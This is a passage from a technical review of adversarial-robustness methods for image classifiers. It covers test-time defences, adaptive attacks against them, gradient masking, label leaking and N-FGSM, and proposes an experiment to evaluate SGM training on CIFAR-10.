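Another substitute for the label is the entropy of the prediction, −Σ꜀ p꜀ ln p꜀, which is high when the network is unsure. In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) lower this entropy at test time with a method called dent. Dent adjusts the amount of blur applied to the image and the scale and shift values in the network's normalisation layers, and resets them between batches.

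Dent raised the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained network under AutoAttack from 43.2% to 52.3%. A version that adjusts the normalisation values separately for each image reached 71.8%. Lowering entropy also tends to strengthen whatever the network already predicts, so a gain this large is as suspect as the anti-adversary results.

Wang and colleagues designed two attacks specifically against dent. One computes perturbations against the network with dent's adjustments switched off, the same kind of attack that defeated the anti-adversary layer. The other mixes clean and adversarial images in a batch to disturb the adjustments they share.

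### Nine defences under adapted attacks

Croce and colleagues evaluated a wider range of methods, covering nine defences. Seven change the input, and two change the network's internal values. The attacker knows the whole defence and its weights, but not the random numbers it will draw. All the tests used CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, except one at 2/255.

A standard attack often fails against such a defence because the gradient has to pass through the defence's own optimisation. Croce and colleagues chose an attack to suit each case, usually building on AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD:

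- Where the defence was hard to differentiate, they used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the defence in full, and the backward pass treats it as though it had left the image unchanged.
- Where the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over repeated runs, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EoT).
- Where gradients through the defence were unhelpful, they transferred perturbations from the base network or used RayS.

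The table compares the accuracy that each defence's developers reported with the accuracy under the adapted attack. The "base" column gives the accuracy of the same network without the defence, and the last column shows how many times longer a prediction takes.

| Defence | Adapted attack | Reported | Re-measured | Base | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that solves a differential equation | Transferred PGD | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
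| Hedge Defense | Transferred PGD, BPDA, EoT | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Step away from what a detector calls adversarial | PGD, BPDA | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | PGD, BPDA, EoT | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Anti-adversary layer | RayS | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Corrections to internal values (2/255) | PGD, BPDA | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Agreement between augmented copies | PGD, BPDA | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
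| One step guided by a discriminator | PGD | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Denoising with a generative model | PGD, EoT | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The 34.5% in the sixth row is Croce and colleagues' own reproduction of a result originally reported as 50%.

The first four defences lowered the accuracy of networks that were already robust. The largest loss was 5.5 points, or 5.1 on CIFAR-100, for the method that trains a second network to detect adversarial images and then moves each input towards what that network classifies as clean. The other three lost one or two points, but these losses are less certain because the attacks on the base and defended networks were not identical. In the contrastive test, Croce and colleagues also had to cut the batch size from 512 to 50, which may have weakened the defence.

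The last four defences improved on base networks that had almost no robustness, but three of the defences still classified fewer than 13% of the attacked images correctly. The exception was denoising, which had a substantial gain of 33.7 points. It removes noise with a separate model of natural images, so it adds information that the classifier lacks. Even so, PGD training gives a ResNet-18 about 48% accuracy under AutoAttack, with no extra computation at test time.

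The attack on the method that compares augmented copies shows why defences of this kind are hard to test. For each image, the defence searches for a small change that makes the network's outputs on two augmented copies agree. It takes five steps at each of eleven perturbation sizes and keeps the best result. The defence scored 51.02% in the original test, which used FGSM on the base network. When Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the search's intermediate images and ran 1,000 attack steps, the score fell to 3.7%.

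They do not rule out test-time adaptation. A defence's extra computation might become an advantage if it created far more work for the attacker than for the defender, but none of the nine defences achieved this.

### Correcting images that a detector has flagged

If a separate check has already identified the image as adversarial, the direction is easier to choose, because the current prediction is presumably wrong and the program can ascend the loss for that label. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, do this for cases where rejecting an image is not enough, such as when a car must still recognise an altered stop sign as a stop sign.

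The simplest version of this defence computes one FGSM direction for the flagged image, using the wrong label that the network currently predicts. It raises ε in steps of 0.001 until the label changes, and takes the new label as the correction. This increases the loss for the original prediction, whereas the anti-adversary rule decreases it. Other versions use repeated sign steps or DeepFool, an attack that moves the input towards the nearest decision boundary.

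The correction works if the nearest other class is the original one. This is likely when the attacker looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, because the image then lies just beyond the boundary it crossed. Morimoto and colleagues tested the correction against seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each combination of attack and dataset. It restored the correct label in at least 91% of cases for each combination, and usually in more than 98%. The lowest rates were for FGSM on one dataset and for LocalSearch, an attack that uses only the network's output probabilities and can leave images far from the boundary.

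These rates apply only to images that were correctly classified before a successful attack, and the detector would still have to catch them. The program keeps going until the label changes, so a clean image that was correctly classified but flagged by mistake ends up with a wrong label. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images, and the network had classified them all correctly, that 5% will be mislabelled.

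None of the seven attacks in this test was designed with the correction in mind. An attacker who knew about it could push the image well past the boundary, or into a region where the nearest alternative is a third class. In the second case, ascending the loss for "dog" might change the altered cat image's label to "fox" instead of "cat". Morimoto and colleagues acknowledge that both situations make correction harder, and their default attacks mostly avoid them because they search for small changes. The attacker could also try to fool the detector, and if that worked, the correction would never run.

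## How do the defences compare under stronger attacks?

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best single-step training methods in the comparison below keep about 48% accuracy under PGD, while training on ten-step PGD keeps 51% and plain FGSM training keeps none. SGM can't be ranked with these methods because Mosca and Magoulas attacked their networks only with FGSM, and a network can withstand FGSM without being robust.

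### Why surviving FGSM is weak evidence

A single step is a weak attack even on an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues attacked two Inception v3 networks, an ordinary one and one trained on one-step adversarial examples. They moved ImageNet images towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, in either one full step or ten steps of one grey level each.

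| Training | Accuracy after one full step | Accuracy after ten small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| On one-step examples | 74.5% | 3.0% |

Training raised accuracy by 47 points under the one-step attack and by about one point under the repeated attack. When the repeated attack's small steps instead increased the loss for the true label, the trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (23.5% against 26.4%). A tester who used only one-step attacks would have mistaken almost all of the 47-point gain for robustness. SGM's best result, a gain of about 16 points on CIFAR-10, also comes from a test that used only a one-step attack.

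### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how training can produce such a gap. FGSM training lowers the loss at one point near each image, the point x′ that FGSM picks. The weights can achieve this by making the loss low everywhere within the budget, so that

L(θ, x′, y) ≈ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0.

A model can also reach a low FGSM training loss by distorting the loss surface so that the input gradient points in a direction that barely increases the loss. The loss at the FGSM example x′ is then far below the maximum within the allowed perturbation, and a stronger attack can still find adversarial examples. This solution and the robust one give the same low training loss, so FGSM training does not favour the robust one.

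The harmless gradient is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden and extreme form of it.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for gradient masking in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin's team had trained on one-step examples. Over 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss of an iterative attack on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained one. (These figures must be shares of the iterative attack's loss, because they fall as the one-step attack gets worse, although the paper describes the first as getting "within 19%" of the best loss.) The cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the trained one.

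The gradients' average length was 0.17 in the trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one, so they had not vanished. A masked network can therefore have large gradients that point the wrong way, and a tester who checks only their size will miss the problem.

Perturbations computed on other networks showed the weakness more directly. An attack should normally do more damage when it uses the target network's own gradients than when it uses another network's. The next table gives error rates on 10,000 images for the one-step attack towards the least likely class, with a perturbation limit of 16/256.

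| Source of the perturbation | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| The other Inception v3 in this table | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| Ordinary Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Ordinary Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |

As expected, the ordinary network is harmed more by perturbations computed from its own gradients than by those from another network. The trained network shows the reverse. It misclassifies about 22% of clean images, and perturbations from its own gradients add only about 4 points of error, while those from Inception v4 add about 14. The trained network's perturbations are also the least harmful to the ordinary network, which never saw such perturbations in training, so they must be weak in themselves.

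This had already happened to a lesser degree with Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM-trained MNIST network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that transferred images fooled it slightly more often than images made with its own gradients.

The loss curves most sharply near the original image, so an attacker can get a better gradient by moving away first. Tramèr's team used part of the perturbation budget for a random step, computed the gradient at the new position and used the rest for a sign step. This caused more errors than FGSM with the same budget, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

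Masking is possible because the same weights classify the images and determine the perturbations. Ensemble Adversarial Training takes some perturbations from other networks with fixed weights, so the network being trained can't weaken them. Networks trained this way held up much better against transferred attacks, but Vivek and Babu (2020) note in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* that multi-step attacks still succeed when the attacker has the network's weights.

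SGM has a little of the same protection because its stored updates come from earlier weights, but experience with fixed networks suggests that separating the perturbations from the current weights is not enough.

### What the loss surface looks like

Vivek and Babu tracked the onset of masking on CIFAR-10 by training a wide residual network (WideResNet-28-10) on FGSM examples and testing it after about 4,000 and 60,000 weight updates. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD raised the average loss by similar amounts at a budget of 8/255. By 60,000, PGD raised it far more than FGSM did.

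They also plotted the loss as a surface around an image. The two horizontal axes measure movement along the sign of the gradient and along a random pattern of signs, and the height is the loss. The surface had no sharp bends early in FGSM training, but late in training it curved sharply right beside the image, so the slope at the image poorly predicted the loss a few grey levels away. A network trained on PGD examples had no sharp curvature at either stage, and its FGSM and PGD losses stayed close.

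The same experiments suggest two checks that need little computation. A tester can raise the strength of an FGSM attack gradually from zero and plot the average loss, which rose steadily for the PGD-trained network but not for the FGSM-trained one. A training program can also compare the network's outputs on one-step and iterative adversarial versions of the same images. During FGSM training, these outputs began to diverge after about 8,000 updates. Vivek and Babu added the distance between them to the training loss as a penalty to discourage gradient masking.

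The published SGM results allow a rough version of the first check. On CIFAR-10, the SGM network's accuracy fell at every increase in attack strength. But the results cover only four widely spaced strengths, so they could miss a rise in accuracy between them, and an unprotected network's accuracy also declines steadily.

### Label leaking

Label leaking can also inflate accuracy under FGSM. It made an FGSM-trained ImageNet network more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The pattern that FGSM adds depends on the image's true label. If the patterns for cats differ consistently from those for dogs, the network can learn to use the pattern and rely less on the animal.

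The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested on steps towards the least likely class, which don't use the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack at 8/255. The effect also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

A label counts as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the one made without it. By this measure, Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network leaked 79 of 10,000 labels at ε = 0.3. No one had noticed, because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented. Labels can therefore leak even when accuracy is lower on FGSM examples than on clean ones.

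A network trained with SGM could learn patterns in its stored updates in the same way and then recognise related ones in FGSM test images. Mosca and Magoulas's results don't rule this out. A tester can remove the leak by computing the attack from the network's predicted label, as Kurakin's team recommended.

Label leaking and gradient masking need separate checks. Tramèr's team found gradient masking in an Inception network trained on steps towards the least likely class, which do not reveal the true label.

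### Noise-augmented FGSM

N-FGSM, the noise-augmented method of de Jorge and colleagues, changes random-start FGSM in two ways: the noise can exceed the budget, and the method doesn't clip the result to the budget. The changes belong together because clipping after large noise can remove some or all of the gradient's effect. Suppose the budget is 8 grey levels and the noise moves a pixel value from 120 to 132. The sign step then takes it to 140 or 124, depending on the gradient. Clipping would change these values to 128 and 124, reducing the difference between them from 16 levels to 4. If the noise had moved the value to 136, clipping would give 128 in both cases, and the gradient would have no effect.

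De Jorge's team therefore treat the noise as data augmentation. The attack starts from the noisy image and has its full budget around that image. In their tests, clipping reduced robustness, and the reduction was larger with stronger noise. The shape of the noise seems unimportant, since accuracy under PGD was 48.34% with Gaussian noise and 48.12% with uniform noise of the same standard deviation.

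Other measurements suggest that N-FGSM avoids gradient masking. After plain and random-start FGSM training collapsed, the models' input gradients grew by several orders of magnitude and the loss surface became distorted. With N-FGSM, the gradients stayed small and the loss surface stayed close to linear. Training on noise alone gave some protection against small perturbations but little against larger ones, so the sign step is still necessary.

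### The comparison on CIFAR-10

The table compares these methods on an 18-layer residual network (PreActResNet-18), with a budget of 8/255 in both training and testing. PGD here takes 50 steps from each of ten random starting points. The table gives training compute as the number of forward-and-backward passes for each weight update.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
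| Ordinary* | 94.03% | 0.00% | – | 1 |
| Plain FGSM | 86.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2 |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.05% | 46.08% | 42.80%* | 2 |
| N-FGSM | 80.58% | 48.12% | 44.36% | 2 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.90% | 48.14% | 44.11% | about 6 |
| Two-step PGD | 81.41% | 49.58% | – | 3 |
| Ten-step PGD | 80.71% | 51.33% | – | 11 |

The figures without an asterisk are averages over three runs by de Jorge and colleagues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the others on their own networks of the same design, using 1,000 test images for the attacks, so the two sets are not directly comparable. A dash means neither team published a figure. The number of passes for GradAlign, which penalises changes in the gradient's direction, is converted from its threefold training time.

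De Jorge's team describe ten-step PGD as needing ten times as much computation as N-FGSM, but this counts only the attack. With the weight update included, PGD takes 11 passes and N-FGSM takes 2, a ratio of 5.5.

N-FGSM and GradAlign are equally robust here, and N-FGSM takes a third of the time. Compared with a random start, N-FGSM gains 2.0 points under PGD but loses 3.5 on clean images, so its overall accuracy is higher only if an attacker alters more than about 63% of the images. Its stronger advantage is stability. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, random-start training scored 0.00% under PGD at the same budget, while N-FGSM scored 49.53%.

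The AutoAttack column is also a check for gradient masking. N-FGSM and GradAlign each lose about four points relative to PGD. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, the accuracy of random-start training fell 2.3 points from 45.10%. They note that AutoAttack commonly lowers PGD-based figures by two or three points at this budget. A network that relied on masked gradients would typically lose much more, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks doesn't use gradients.

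The ranking depends heavily on the budget. The next table gives PGD accuracy for the same architecture, trained and tested at each budget.

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 79.35% | 67.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 79.43% | 67.09% | 48.12% | 36.43% | 27.67% |
| Ten-step PGD | 79.47% | 68.29% | 51.33% | 39.93% | 32.22% |

At 2/255, plain FGSM training is as good as ten-step PGD and needs less than a fifth of the passes. The loss is nearly linear over such a short distance, so extra steps add little. The choice of method matters much more at larger budgets. It also matters more on the photographs of house numbers, where N-FGSM trails ten-step PGD by 8.3 points at 8/255 instead of 3.2.

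### How far single-step training lies behind

Additional regularisers can close the remaining accuracy gap under PGD. De Jorge and colleagues added the regulariser from GAT, an earlier single-step method, to N-FGSM. PGD accuracy at 8/255 rose to 51.80%, slightly above that of ten-step PGD training, but clean accuracy fell to 78.28%.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the gap to PGD training was similarly small under AutoAttack, at 2.7 points for N-FGSM and 0.6 points for stored starting points.

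The highest published accuracies are well above all of these. The strongest network in Wu and colleagues' 2021 tests classified 66.16% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, almost 22 points more than N-FGSM in the table above. The best accuracy available today is at least that high.

The number of gradient steps probably explains little of that lead. Moving from the 18-layer network to WideResNet-28-10 raised N-FGSM by 1.4 points and ten-step PGD by 1.3, leaving a gap of about three points between them. Training data matters too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, citing Croce and Hein's evaluation, wrote in 2020 that only semi-supervised methods, which add unlabelled images to the training set, had improved on standard PGD training. Comparing N-FGSM with a record-holding network therefore mixes the effects of training method, network size and data.

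### A fair test of SGM

SGM has no row in these tables because the 2018 paper reports no PGD or AutoAttack result for it. AutoAttack did not exist until 2020, but PGD was already in use. A new experiment could test SGM against both attacks with the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. MNIST would be a poor choice because Tramèr and colleagues found that turning every pixel black or white gives similar robustness there without adversarial training.

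Each form of training in the experiment would answer a different question about SGM.

| Training | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Do the input updates have any effect? |
| Random noise, kept between epochs | Does the direction of the gradient matter? |
| Plain FGSM and N-FGSM | Does SGM do better than a fixed sign step? |
| Ten-step PGD | How far is SGM from a strong defence? |

The noise should have the same Euclidean length as SGM's updates at each epoch, so the networks differ only in the direction of the changes. N-FGSM is necessary because plain FGSM training will probably collapse at 8/255, and beating a collapsed network would prove little. Networks in a matched set should start from the same weights, as they did in 2018.

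Every method should run with and without random crops and flips. SGM should run in two versions, one that reverses the crop or flip before storing an update and one that doesn't. Comparing the two would show whether misaligned updates caused the missing gains on augmented data.

Tests of the input learning rate, λ, should include −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1, which cover the range that Mosca and Magoulas recommended, and larger values such as 5 and 20. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, small rates may do almost nothing. If an input gradient has length 0.1, an update with λ = 0.2 has length 0.02, while a sign step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has length 1.74. It would take 87 updates in exactly the same direction to cover that distance. The researchers should choose λ separately for the augmented and unaugmented networks, based on PGD accuracy on images held out from training.

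The program should record how far each stored image has moved from its original. Retraining at the chosen rate with the total change clipped to 8/255 would show whether any benefit depends on letting the images drift without limit.

The attacker should change the unwhitened image, with pixel budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. To test the 2018 preprocessing as well, the researchers can make whitening the network's first layer, so that the gradient passes back through it and the budget still refers to real grey levels. The smallest budget is the most likely to reveal a weak effect, because even an ordinary network can keep some accuracy at that budget.

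**Attacks.** Each network should face these attacks, computed with its own gradients where the attack uses them:

- FGSM, with the true label and with the predicted label, to connect the results with those of 2018 and reveal any label leaking.
- PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, for comparison with the tables above.
- AutoAttack, as a standard final measure.
- Square Attack alone on all the test images, because AutoAttack's combined score doesn't show whether a gradient-free attack beats PGD.
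- PGD images made with the matched ordinary network, to test for masking and to settle whether a shared set of test images could have produced the 2018 gains.

Five runs of each final configuration should be enough to detect differences of about a point, since the stable methods in the CIFAR-10 comparison varied by less than 0.6 points between runs. Adding three runs for each rate in the sweep brings the total to a little over 100 training runs. At the training times that Pan and Yao measured, these would take roughly 70 hours, excluding the attacks, so a small research group could run the experiment.

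The main possible results would have these meanings:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SGM beats ordinary training under FGSM, but both score near zero under PGD at every budget | SGM weakens one-step attacks without making the network robust. |
| SGM does well under PGD, but Square Attack or transferred images fool it more often | The network masks its gradients. |
| SGM does well under FGSM only when the attack uses the true label | The network has learned to read leaked labels. |
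| SGM and random noise gain equally under AutoAttack | The gradient's direction adds nothing, and noise is simpler. |
| SGM beats noise under every attack but trails N-FGSM | The updates work, but a fixed step with fresh noise works better. |
| SGM matches N-FGSM | SGM gives the same robustness for half the passes, at the cost of storing an altered training set. |
| The gain with augmentation appears only when the program realigns the updates | Misalignment explains the missing gains of 2018. |
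| The gain disappears with augmentation even after realignment | Augmentation already provides what SGM offers. |
| Negative rates work as well as positive ones | Training on harder images is not the reason for the benefit. |

Several of these results could occur together, and the answer may change with the perturbation budget. SGM might clearly beat ordinary training at 2/255 and still score near zero at 8/255. It would then defend against very small perturbations, but it would need to be compared with plain FGSM training, which already matches ten-step PGD at 2/255.
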